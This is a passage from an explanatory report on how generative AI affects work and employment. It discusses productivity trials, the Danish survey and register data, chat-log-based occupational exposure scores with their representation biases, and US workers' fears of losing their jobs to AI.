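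Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, through companies that run survey panels. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several documents about a business problem and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. The researchers gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and offered up to about $18 in gift cards for good answers.

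Without AI, people with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with more education did better than about 71% of those with less. With AI, both groups improved and the gap shrank by about three quarters, to 0.139 standard deviations. When the researchers then took the assistant away and asked further questions about the same problem, people with less education who had used it still did slightly better than those who had not, but they were 0.2 standard deviations behind the more educated group.

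These results are relevant to displacement even though the experiment did not measure jobs. If AI lets someone with a high-school diploma write a reply nearly as good as a college graduate's, an employer can hire that person at a lower wage. The graduate loses an opening, although the number of jobs stays the same.

AI helped less in a smaller experiment from 2025. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without AI. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it.

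A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, published in 2026, measured something closer to the hours an employer saves. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the usual system, in which two radiologists read each scan. Radiologists with AI support did 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 under the usual system, and found more cancers. Because the trial had a comparison group, nobody had to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. But this AI was an image-reading system rather than a chatbot, and reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

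### Firms, tasks and people

As in METR's trials, random assignment can't make the participants resemble everyone else. The result still depends on which firms agree to take part, which tasks the researchers choose and who does them.

Firms usually host trials because they expect a tool to work and can count their staff's output. The support desk that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied fits well, because its work is mostly text and the company logs every issue an agent resolves. Microsoft owns GitHub, so Microsoft's developers probably had better help with Copilot than developers at a typical firm would.

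Hunt Allcott measured this kind of site selection in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), using a programme run by the company Opower that tried to save energy by sending households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Electricity and gas companies tested the programme in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used the first ten trials to predict the results of the next 101. The prediction was substantially too high, even though each trial was sound and he had detailed data on the households.

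Companies in areas with strong environmental views tended to adopt the programme first, and their customers responded more to the letters. Companies also started with households that used a lot of energy, which had the most to save, and added the others later. Running ten trials instead of one did not remove the error, because all ten took place at these early sites.

Nobody has tested one AI tool at enough firms to repeat Allcott's analysis. Cui and colleagues studied three companies, too few to predict the results at a fourth. For AI, the bias could also be in the opposite direction, with early trials understating the gains at later firms. The first firms to host trials got the weakest models, and a firm with excellent staff may have less to gain than an ordinary firm that adopts later.

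The choice of tasks probably has a larger effect. More than 70% of the experiments reviewed in *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) used simple, well-defined tasks. The review rates a task's complexity by the knowledge it needs, how clear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks and how much context the worker has to know. Writing a press release from a sheet of facts is simple by this standard, unlike deciding whether the company should apologise.

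A consultant who spends a quarter of her week on tasks like the ones GPT-4 handled well would save about 6% of her hours, compared with 25% on the trial's tasks, before counting the tasks on which AI made consultants worse. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that gains shrink as the setting comes closer to ordinary work: roughly 20% to 60% in controlled experiments, 15% to 30% in workplace experiments, and generally less in observational studies.

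When novices and experts gain different amounts from AI, the average gain depends on the mix of the two. Suppose AI raises a novice support agent's output by 34% and does nothing for an expert's. A call centre where 40% of agents are novices gains about 14% on average, and one where 10% are novices gains about 3%. Each figure is correct for its own call centre, but a forecaster needs to know the share of novices in the whole occupation.

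Novices do not always gain most from AI assistance. In a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of them an adviser based on GPT-4. On average, it made no clear difference to revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those that had been struggling did 8% to 10% worse. Cruces and colleagues also cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mostly to experienced ones. In several of the best-known trials, novices gained most partly because a chatbot can do most of a simple task for anyone who pastes in its answer, whereas a business owner has to judge whether the advice is good.

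### How the Danish study worked

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in their normal jobs, so they didn't have to choose firms or tasks. They worked with Statistics Denmark, which can write to every Dane's digital mailbox. They picked eleven occupations in which a chatbot can save time on at least one task: accountants, customer-support staff, financial advisers, HR staff, IT support staff, journalists, legal professionals, marketing staff, office clerks, software developers and teachers. These occupations account for about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark.

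For each occupation, they chose workplaces at random and invited the staff in that occupation, or a sample of them at the largest workplaces. They sent 115,000 invitations in late 2023 and again in late 2024. The second round, which supplies most of the results, brought usable answers from about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, or 21.6% of those invited. That is about ten times the reply rate to METR's emails, though most people still did not answer.

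To test whether the majority who didn't answer their survey differed from those who did, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly offered people prizes ranging from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. If reluctant people use AI less, larger prizes should bring in more people who don't use it. They concluded that answers did not differ systematically, but one measure of use at work was about two percentage points lower among people offered the larger prizes. The largest prize raised the response rate by only about three points, from 20% to 23%. If these few extra people lowered the average by two points, only about a third of them used AI, compared with about half of the others. This calculation is rough because the published figures are rounded, but it suggests that the survey overstates use somewhat.

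Statistics Denmark could link each answer to official monthly records of the person's pay, hours and occupation. These records begin long before ChatGPT and run to December 2024. They also cover colleagues who did not answer the survey and people who have left the workplace, so they avoid the survivorship bias of a survey that reaches only people in work.

### Separating AI from the people who choose it

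Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement, and other users earned about 4% more. These gaps don't show that chatbots raise pay, because the same users had earned more before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore measured how the gaps changed after the release.

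As with Anthropic's engineers, this does not help if people take up AI just as their work is about to change anyway. Employers' policies help avoid this problem, because a boss's decision to encourage chatbots has little to do with any one worker's prospects. About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbots, another 21% said theirs allowed them, and 6% said theirs banned them.

Firms that encourage chatbot use tend to be slightly younger and more productive, and private firms are more likely to encourage it than public employers. But these characteristics and firm size explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, so many otherwise similar firms have different policies. In the 2025 version of the study, encouragement raised the share of workers using chatbots by 36 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard could then compare workers by their employer's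 policy, whether or not they used a chatbot themselves.

This comparison is fairer but less sensitive. The policy changed the behaviour of only 36 people in every 100, so if using a chatbot raised pay by 5%, encouraged workers as a group would earn only 1.8% more than the rest. The comparison could also mislead if employers that encouraged chatbot use differed from the others in some unrecorded way that affects pay, but this is less likely because pay and employment had followed similar paths under both kinds of employer before ChatGPT.

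### Time saved, pay and jobs

On average, Danish workers who had used a chatbot for work said it saved them 3% of their working hours. The table sets these savings beside the result of the closest trial:

| Occupation | Hours saved by users | Closest trial |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 6.1% | 37% less time on writing tasks |
| Software developers | 5.6% | 26% more pull requests |
| HR | 3.5% | 37% less time on writing tasks |
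| IT support | 3.5% | 15% more issues resolved per hour |
| Customer support | 3.0% | 15% more issues resolved per hour |
| Legal | 2.6% | – |
| Journalists | 2.5% | – |
| Office clerks | 2.2% | – |
| Financial advisers | 1.9% | – |
| Accountants | 1.6% | – |
| Teachers | 0.7% | – |

The Danish figures are rough self-reports. Workers chose a range for the time they saved on days they used chatbots, and Humlum and Vestergaard counted everyone who chose "more than an hour" as saving 90 minutes.

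The official records show no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or who said they saved more than an hour on each day of use. Workers' own reports matched the records, with 97.7% of users saying chatbots had not affected their pay. The estimates for single occupations are much less precise, and in the 2025 version they generally ruled out only effects larger than 6%.

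Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut staff or slow their hiring compared with the others, and the study rules out a difference of more than 2% in total hours. That only narrowly rules out the possibility that every saved hour became a job cut, which would have produced a difference slightly above 2%. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in several of these occupations, as it has in the United States, but their share of jobs fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbots at these workplaces could explain at most 0.14 of the 0.6 percentage points by which the share of young workers fell.

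### Why the gains were smaller than in the trials

The trials covered the occupations where chatbots help most. In the table, reported savings are at least 3% in all five occupations with a comparable trial and below 3% in all six without one. An average of the trials therefore leaves out teachers, accountants and office clerks, who also far outnumber marketing staff.

Differences in occupation can't explain the whole gap, because customer-support staff in Denmark saved 3% of their hours while agents in the trial handled 15% more issues per hour. The trials measured people doing work for which AI is useful all the time, whereas the typical Danish user opened a chatbot only every third or fourth day and saved 6% to 7% of working time on those days. The overall average saving is somewhat higher than the result of multiplying the share of days by the saving per day, presumably because the most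 frequent users also save the most each time.

The average saving also depends on who counts as a user. The Danish average includes people who had tried a chatbot at work a few times in a year. The American survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming found savings of 5.4% among users, but counted only people who had used AI in the previous week. The Danish definition would produce a lower figure for a similar workforce.

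Employers also gave workers less support than researchers give trial participants, who get a suitable task, a tool and often training. Among Danish workers whose employers did not encourage chatbot use, provide a chatbot or offer training, 41% had used chatbots and 7% used them daily. Where employers did all three, the shares were 93% and 28%. Marketing staff and software developers whose employers encouraged chatbots saved about 7% of their hours, still well below the trial results.

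Humlum and Vestergaard point out that one kind of selection makes the gap between the trials and the Danish figures harder to explain. Trials estimate the gain for everyone who takes part, including people who would never have chosen to use AI. The Danish figures describe people who chose to use it, probably because they expected to benefit. If so, the average Danish worker would have gained even less. If Danish users also overestimated their savings, as the developers in METR's trial did, the true gap is even wider.

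### From small effects to rapid currents

The 2025 version of the study had records up to June 2024 and concluded that its findings "challenge narratives of imminent labor market transformations". The March 2026 version adds six months of records, and its conclusion is more cautious. Humlum and Vestergaard still find no change in pay or hours, but they now stress how much work has changed within jobs. Among users whose employers had taken no initiative on AI, 8% said chatbots had given them new tasks, compared with about 17% to 18% where employers had. Some of these tasks exist only because of AI, such as teachers having to spot homework that a chatbot wrote.

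The new version also found that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially into IT support and office work. The pay of those who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other Danish workers. Chatbots may have helped them into better jobs, or people who had just started a new job may have had more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

The survey's design makes moves into the eleven occupations easier to see than moves out. Everyone invited in 2024 worked in one of those occupations that June, so the survey could not reach someone who had left them for other work, such as an IT worker who had become a shop assistant. Humlum and Vestergaard used official records to follow people who were at the workplaces before ChatGPT, and found no sign that encouraging chatbot use had pushed them into other occupations.

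### Whether the Danish result still holds

The Danish study covers older AI. Most users in 2024 had ChatGPT, and the records end before agents were in wide use, so the result is poor evidence about what AI will do to jobs in 2027. But the age of the tools doesn't explain why the Danish gains were smaller than those in the early trials, because those trials tested AI that was as old or older.

A result from one small country might also not hold elsewhere. Collective agreements cover the pay and conditions of about 81% of Danish workers, and rigid pay scales could hide a gain from AI. But most workers in the study negotiate part of their pay each year. Software developers, who bargain individually, showed no more effect than teachers, whose pay unions and employers set centrally. Danish employers can also hire and fire about as easily as American ones. In a study of more than 12,000 European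 firms, included in Imas's review, Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% without reducing employment in the short run.

The records cover employees, so they miss some people who are easier to replace. If a Danish company stopped paying a freelance translator, the records would show no change in its staff. Demand for freelance writing and translation on online platforms fell by 20% to 50% after ChatGPT's release, according to research that Humlum and Vestergaard cite. They argue that freelancers are a special case, because companies can drop them at once and because few occupations are as easy for a chatbot to replace as proofreading.

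The short window is the most serious objection, and newer Danish data support it. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They estimated each firm's employment trend before that year and measured how far employment later departed from it. Compared with firms that did not use AI, adopters were 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The shortfall came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than laying anyone off. Adopters' employment was about 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% below in other occupations.

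The 6% shortfall after two years exceeds Humlum and Vestergaard's 2% limit for total hours, but the two studies compare different groups. The central bank's economists studied a small set of early adopters, while Humlum and Vestergaard studied the 43% of workers whose employers encouraged chatbots by late 2024. Many workers at other employers also used chatbots, which makes any difference between them and the encouraged workers harder to detect.

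Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. A small firm that expects weak sales may adopt AI to save money and would have hired less anyway. Bonin and colleagues also found no clear effect on employment in Denmark as a whole. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, thinks people who might have joined these firms found work elsewhere.

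The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. The early adopters resemble Allcott's first ten sites, so later adopters may cut their hiring by less than they did. Later adopters may also cut it by more, because they started with better AI. The same monthly records will show which is true once these firms have had two or three years to adjust.

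## Chat logs as a measure of which jobs are exposed

Humlum and Vestergaard studied eleven occupations in which a chatbot could save time. Researchers who study a whole economy need an exposure score for every occupation to see whether jobs with high scores grow more slowly than the rest. Many now build these scores from the conversation logs of AI companies. The logs record what people did with AI, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories or estimates. But each company can log only its own users, who are not a cross-section of the workforce.

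### How a conversation becomes a score

The Anthropic Economic Index reports what people use Claude for. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to the closest task description in O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up about 800 occupations. A request to draft a reply to an angry customer, for example, might match a customer service task. Adding up the conversations for all of an occupation's tasks gives the number about that occupation's work.

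Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, turned these data into a score called observed exposure. They started from ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether a language model could at least double the speed of each task. A task counts as covered if the raters thought a model could do this and Claude's logs contain enough work-related conversations about the task. Covered tasks get full weight if people hand them over to Claude completely and half weight if people do them with Claude's help. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

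Suppose clerks spend half their time on data entry that Claude can do alone, 30% on letters that people write with Claude's help, and 20% on greeting visitors. Their occupation scores 50% for the data entry, 15% for the letters and nothing for the visitors, or 65% in total.

Computer programmers have the highest score, 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, because their tasks appear too rarely in the logs. An occupation can score zero even if some of its workers use AI. Bick and colleagues found that in 80% of occupations, at least one in five workers uses it.

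Most scores are far below what the raters thought possible. Their ratings imply that AI could help with 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude covers only 33%. The raters also thought AI could speed up authorising prescription refills, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do this. Legal limits, pharmacy software and the need for a person to check the result can keep people from using AI where it would help.

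Massenkoff and McCrory give some evidence that their score is meaningful. For every additional 10 percentage points of coverage, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034. The feasibility ratings alone show no such link. This support is modest, because the projections are forecasts, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that past ones added little predictive value beyond extending existing trends. They also found that the ranking of occupations barely changes when they alter their judgement calls, such as how much use is enough for a task to count, but every version relies on data from the same company's users.

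Other researchers treat such scores as a fixed property of an occupation, like the amount of heavy lifting it involves. For example, Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, divided 321 occupations by whether their Claude-based score reached 0.5, and compared wages and employment in the two groups from 2015 to 2025. Their comparison depends on the score describing the occupation, not the people who happened to be using Claude when Anthropic collected the data.

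### Conversations per worker

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tested that assumption. They measure how well a platform represents each occupation with a ratio, ψ (the Greek letter psi):

ψ = share of the platform's conversations ÷ share of employment

If ψ is 1, the occupation has as many conversations as expected for its size. The table shows this ratio for Claude conversations from February 2026. The enterprise figures cover companies that connect their own software to Claude. The last column comes from the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming and covers every AI product in late 2024.

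| Occupations | Share of US jobs | Consumer conversations | Enterprise conversations | ψ, consumer | ψ, enterprise | Used AI at work in past week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 9.5 | 15.2 | 46% |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 2.3 | 0.5 | 34% |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 20% |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 47% |
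| Food preparation | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8% |

Managers are as likely as computing workers to use AI, yet their ratio is below 1. This is probably mainly because Anthropic's software matches conversations to tasks without information about the user's job. When Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in 2026 and linked their answers to their sessions, 23% of the users were managers, but only 4% of the sessions concerned management tasks. A restaurant manager's request to fix a spreadsheet formula, for example, may count toward the total for computing.

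The matching also favours vague task descriptions. Bick and colleagues found that it puts too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. Yin and Ogut cite an example from that research, in which more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to editing written materials, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include that task.

### Dividing by the representation ratio

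Yin and Ogut describe a score built from chat logs with an equation. Without the subscripts for occupation and platform, it is:

M = ψE + η + u

M is the measured score. E is the occupation's true exposure, the share of its tasks in which AI can replace or assist a worker at comparable quality. The term η (eta) is the error that arises when people use the platform for an unusual selection of their tasks, as when programmers ask Claude to write tests but never to plan a project, and u is random error.

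Suppose true exposure is 0.5 in computing and 0.05 in food preparation, and both errors are zero. On consumer logs, computing scores 9.5 × 0.5 = 4.75 and food preparation scores 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, so a tenfold difference in exposure becomes a more than thousandfold difference in scores. On enterprise logs, the same computing work scores 15.2 × 0.5 = 7.6.

Yin and Ogut correct for this by dividing the score by ψ:

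M ÷ ψ = E + η ÷ ψ + u ÷ ψ

In the example, this recovers the true values of 0.5 and 0.05. This form of reweighting can't remove η, because no representative survey records how much time workers spend on each O*NET task.

Division also shrinks an error of 0.01 to 0.001 for computing but increases it to about 0.13 for food preparation, more than twice the true exposure. The corrected scores are therefore least reliable for the occupations the logs cover worst, which are the ones the correction is meant to help.

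If a score consists only of conversation shares, dividing by ψ removes all the information about AI and leaves each occupation's share of employment. Computing's 32.3% divided by 9.5 is 3.4%, and food preparation's 0.7% divided by 0.08 is 8.8%. Food preparation then looks 2.6 times as exposed as computing because it employs 2.6 times as many people. Yin and Ogut point out this problem, and in their main employment analysis they reweight only Massenkoff and McCrory's score and one from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, both of which include a judgement of how well AI suits the work.

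### The same employment data with different scores

Yin and Ogut then ran the same employment analysis repeatedly, changing only the exposure score. They used 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey, a government household survey, for 2015 to 2024 to compare how the chance of having a job changed after 2022 in occupations with high and low scores. They don't claim that the analysis measures AI's true effect on jobs. If exposure were a fixed property of an occupation, the choice of logs should have made little difference.

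When exposure is measured with Claude's consumer logs from December 2024, an increase of one standard deviation is associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points. With the logs from February 2026, the fall is 0.22 points, or 1.9 times as large. These are the smallest and largest estimates among the unreweighted scores. Both use the same workers and years, so the choice of logs alone nearly doubles the estimated job loss.

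Over those fourteen months, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute most of this to changes in who used Claude, partly because the estimate moved about four times as much around the launch of Claude Code as when Anthropic only updated the model. Better models may also explain some of it. Chance may too, because the differences between the employment estimates fell just short of statistical significance, although the same test found clear differences for wages.

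The employment estimate also changes sign between Claude's consumer and enterprise logs when Yin and Ogut calculate Massenkoff and McCrory's score from each. The consumer versions give falls in employment of 0.08 to 0.10 points, and the enterprise versions give rises of 0.02 to 0.06, though none of the enterprise estimates is clearly different from zero. When the score is the share of conversations, both kinds of logs give a fall.

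The pandemic is a larger problem. Excluding 2020 and 2021 shrinks the estimated fall for Massenkoff and McCrory's score from 0.139 points to 0.003 and reverses the direction of two of the three comparisons between consumer and enterprise logs. This may be because, in Massenkoff and McCrory's own data, unemployment rose much more in 2020 among workers with low exposure, who tend to have jobs they must do in person. If cooks lose their jobs in 2020 and return by 2023 while accountants work throughout, accountants seem to fall behind after 2022 even if AI has done nothing. Some of the other estimates hold up without those years, including a fall of 0.16 points with Copilot's logs. The results are good evidence that the estimates are unstable, but the user base is only one of the causes.

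Reweighting reduces the estimate for Massenkoff and McCrory's score by 93%, from 0.139 points to 0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero. It reduces the Copilot estimate by 42%, from 0.191 to 0.110. Yin and Ogut expected the Copilot estimate to fall less, because the occupations in Copilot's data resemble the workforce more closely than those in Claude's, so reweighting has less to correct.

The link with the government's projections weakens too. Before reweighting, one standard deviation more exposure goes with 0.70 points less projected growth over the decade, and afterwards with 0.38 points less. In other sources, even the direction of the link varies. Copilot's scores go with 1.50 points less growth and ChatGPT's with 1.74 points more, although OpenAI publishes occupations only in broad groups. When Yin and Ogut used the share of workers who say they use AI at work, an extra standard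 deviation went with 1.67 points more growth. The government often expects the occupations that use AI most to expand, so the link that Massenkoff and McCrory found doesn't hold for AI use in general.

### Why the bounds may miss the true value

Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as bounds. For Massenkoff and McCrory's score, this gives a fall in employment of between 0.01 and 0.14 points. The range depends on the assumption that selection within occupations biases the estimate in the same direction as selection between them. Yin and Ogut consider this plausible because early adopters probably come from the most suitable jobs and start with the most rewarding tasks, but they can't check it with the data AI companies publish.

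If selection between occupations and selection within them bias the estimate in the same direction, the true value should lie outside the range between the original and reweighted estimates. Suppose the true fall is 0.05 points, selection between occupations adds 0.08, and selection within them adds 0.03. The original estimate is then 0.16. Reweighting removes the bias from selection between occupations and leaves an estimate of 0.08, which is still larger than the true value. If selection within occupations instead subtracted 0.03, the original estimate would be 0.10 and the reweighted one 0.02, and the true value would lie between them.

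The true value could also be larger than both. Yin and Ogut's model assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to anything else that affects employment. If so, a flawed score makes the effect of one standard deviation look smaller than it is, much as mislabelling some patients in a drug trial makes the drug look weaker. The true fall would then be at least 0.14 points, apart from sampling error. The pandemic makes the assumption doubtful, but there is still little reason to treat 0.01 and 0.14 as limits on AI's effect.

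### What low use can mean

Dividing by ψ assumes that an occupation has few conversations per worker because the platform happens to attract other people. Low use can have other causes, and the correction improves the measure for some causes and worsens it for others.

AI may be of little use in food preparation. A chatbot can suggest a menu, but it can't chop onions or carry plates. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, computing workers were about six times as likely as food preparation workers to have used AI at work in the past week, and 18 times as likely to use it daily. Only 263 food preparation workers answered, so these multiples are rough. The survey covered all AI products, so Claude's popularity with programmers can't explain the gap. Claude's consumer logs contain about 120 times as many conversations per worker for computing as for food preparation. Part of that gap reflects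 who chooses Claude and part reflects a real difference in how much people use AI, but dividing by ψ removes both.

In the corrected ranking, statistical assistants fall 340 places, and the top occupations become customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. All three employ many people and have few conversations per worker. The high rank of customer service representatives may be a useful warning, because companies can automate whole calls. The high rank of cashiers could reflect how many there are more than anything AI can do at a till.

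Yin and Ogut describe Massenkoff and McCrory's score as weighting feasibility ratings by conversation shares, but Massenkoff and McCrory use the amount of conversation mainly to decide whether a task passes a threshold. A task with ten times the necessary conversations scores no higher than one that just qualifies, so heavy use by programmers can't multiply their score by 9.5. Dividing computing's 33% coverage by 9.5 would give about 3.5%, less than a quarter of the share of work hours that computing workers report spending with AI. A threshold based on conversations per worker might be a better correction.

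Workers may also lack access to AI that would help them. Their employer may ban it, refuse to pay for it, or use a competitor's product (among people who used AI at work in late 2024, 73% used ChatGPT and 12% used Claude). In these cases, a low ratio understates exposure, and reweighting moves the score in the right direction. In Denmark, far more workers used chatbots where their employers supported it, so access can matter a lot in jobs that suit AI.

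The workers may already have lost their jobs. If an insurer replaces its call centre with a system from another AI company, Claude's logs don't record the change. If the system runs on Claude, the correction makes the occupation look less exposed because AI has replaced people in it. Suppose customer service makes up 2% of jobs and 4% of conversations, so ψ is 2 and a score of 70% is corrected to 35%. Employers then cut half of the jobs and give the work to Claude, leaving customer service with 1% of jobs and 6% of conversations. Now ψ is 6, and the same 70% score is corrected to about 12%.

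Yin and Ogut imagine a $10 billion fund for retraining workers. If the government divided it by each occupation's share of Claude's consumer conversations, computing workers would get about $3.2 billion and food preparation workers $70 million. If it divided the fund by employment instead, computing workers would get $340 million and food preparation workers $880 million. Dividing by employment reaches people the logs miss, but it takes no account of AI, so food preparation workers would get the same amount even if no machine could do any of their work.

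### Data that could separate the explanations

An experiment could distinguish low usefulness from lack of access. Researchers could offer free AI tools and training to randomly chosen workers in occupations with few conversations, such as pharmacy assistants and warehouse staff, and compare their use with that of colleagues who received no offer. If pharmacy assistants began using AI every day and warehouse staff ignored it, the scarcity of conversations would reflect poor access in pharmacies and low usefulness in warehouses. The results could change as the tools improve, since a chatbot that is useless in a warehouse today might become useful once it can direct a robot.

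A survey could do some of this more cheaply. Bick and colleagues already survey both users and non-users about their tasks. If they also asked whether employers provide, allow or ban AI, as Humlum and Vestergaard did, they could show how much use varies with access among people who do the same work. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because employers tend to provide AI where they expect it to help.

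Linking surveys to logs, as Anthropic did, shows what job a user has, which helps with the matching errors. Anthropic found that workers think AI can do more of their job than the job's observed exposure score suggests. But because Anthropic invited only Claude users, the survey can't show why other people don't use Claude. Anthropic also dropped users with fewer than five sessions, and women made up only 12% of the linked sample.

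Finding displaced workers requires records that follow people after they leave a job. Danish registers do this, and the US government's monthly household survey asks unemployed people about their last occupation. Researchers could combine such records with enterprise logs to see whether employment falls in the occupations whose tasks companies are automating. They would need each occupation's number of conversations as well as its share of the total, because the share can fall while the occupation's use of AI grows, if use grows faster in other occupations. They would also need data from several AI companies, because otherwise a call centre that switched from Claude to a competitor would look as if it had stopped using AI.

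## What ordinary workers say about losing their jobs to AI

Researchers can use surveys to ask people missing from a company's chat logs whether they expect to lose their job to AI or already have. Economists and pollsters asked Americans these questions throughout 2025 and 2026, and some of the answers seem to contradict each other.

### A one-in-five chance

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 people in the United States in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work. Respondents estimated the chance that they would lose their own job because of generative AI within two years. Workers' average estimate was 20%. It was 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

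Non-users answered this question only in the last wave, because in earlier waves the survey ended before they reached it. The users' average may include those earlier waves, and fear has been rising. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year before. The gap between users and non-users at any single date may therefore be wider than seven points.

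People are also more divided than the average suggests. Among non-users, 53% put their chance of losing their job to AI below 5%. If those people answered 2% on average, the other 47% must have averaged about 36% for the mean to be 18%. Among users, 40% put the chance below 5% and 10% put it above 50%.

As a forecast, 20% is very high. In a workforce of 150 million, it would mean 30 million people losing their jobs to AI in two years, ten times as many as if all the hours Americans say they save were turned into job cuts. In 2024, workers told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that their risk of losing a job for any reason was 13% over the next year, or about 24% over two years, so AI alone would account for most of that risk. Some people probably chose a number to mean "it could happen" rather than to give odds. Losing a job is also different from a lasting fall in employment, since someone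 dismissed in May may start elsewhere in July.

### Whether people learn to fear AI by using it

Among people who use AI at work, those who use it ten more hours a week rate their risk of losing their job to AI 3.2 points higher on average. The link holds among people of the same sex and race, with similar age and education, in the same broad occupational group. The median user spends five hours a week with AI, so someone who spends 25 hours would rate the risk about six points higher than the median user.

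Fear also varies with what people use AI for. Hartley and colleagues split users into a more fearful half and a less fearful half. The less fearful half used AI more for writing (48.5% against 33.9%), while the more fearful half used it more for programming (16.9% against 12.8%) and technology design (18.9% against 12.9%). Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI could replace by using it, well before any losses appear. On this account, someone who drafts emails with AI finds it helpful, while a programmer who watches it write working code sees that it can do a central part of her job.

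The evidence on tasks is the weaker part of this explanation, because nobody asked respondents which tasks were central to their jobs. Software developers who use AI put their risk at 26%, barely above the average for all users. Lawyers and law clerks, who write for a living, put theirs at 11%. These averages come from small groups, but they suggest that having a licence may affect how lawyers see their risk as much as AI's ability to work on contracts does. The link with hours could also run the other way, since an employee who hears rumours of layoffs may use AI more to look indispensable.

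### Whether the losses have followed

Hartley and colleagues then looked for job losses by comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. They predicted the share of workers in each occupation who use AI from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of what AI could do. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, and the share of employed people who became unemployed each month, normally about 1.1%, rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither change is clearly different from zero, and they conclude that the fears have not come true and that the data rule out large-scale displacement.

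The second claim is stronger than the data support. The data rule out only monthly rises in job loss above about 0.37 percentage points. Over two years, a rise of that size would leave almost nine extra people per hundred unemployed, and even the central estimate would add more than three. Workers in highly exposed occupations put their risk of job loss at 21%, compared with 16% among other workers. If predicted AI use in the two groups differs by about ten points, the records are compatible with both the five-point difference that workers expect and no difference. The method compares occupations with one another, so it would also miss any losses that AI caused equally in all of them.

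The sources also cover different periods. The job postings end in February 2025 and the job loss records in November 2025, while people who answered in March 2026 were thinking about the period up to March 2028. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether workers are foreseeing losses that haven't yet shown up in the data or misreading their own experience.

Hartley and colleagues did find a clear effect in one version of their test. With Massenkoff and McCrory's exposure score, which draws on Claude's logs, job postings fell by 11% for every ten points of predicted use. Hartley's team gives this result little weight because the score reflects actual use, and firms may adopt AI because they need to cut costs.

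Workers' fear of losing their jobs may be a poor guide to their risk, because AI users are more likely than non-users to expect a job loss but have so far been laid off less often. For Gallup's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, James and Pendell compared employed people with people who were out of work after a layoff in early 2026. Of those laid off, 62% had used AI once a year or less, against 50% of those still employed. The difference remained after controlling for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. In the technology industry, people who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to have been laid off. This does not prove that using AI protects anyone, since firms may have given the tools first to the teams they meant to keep.

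### Why Anthropic's polls seem to disagree

In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026). Job loss was the most common worry on a list of 20 possible harms from AI, shared by 64% of respondents. It worried 54% of people who use AI at work every day and 70% of people who don't use it. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, by contrast, AI users feared job loss more than non-users did.

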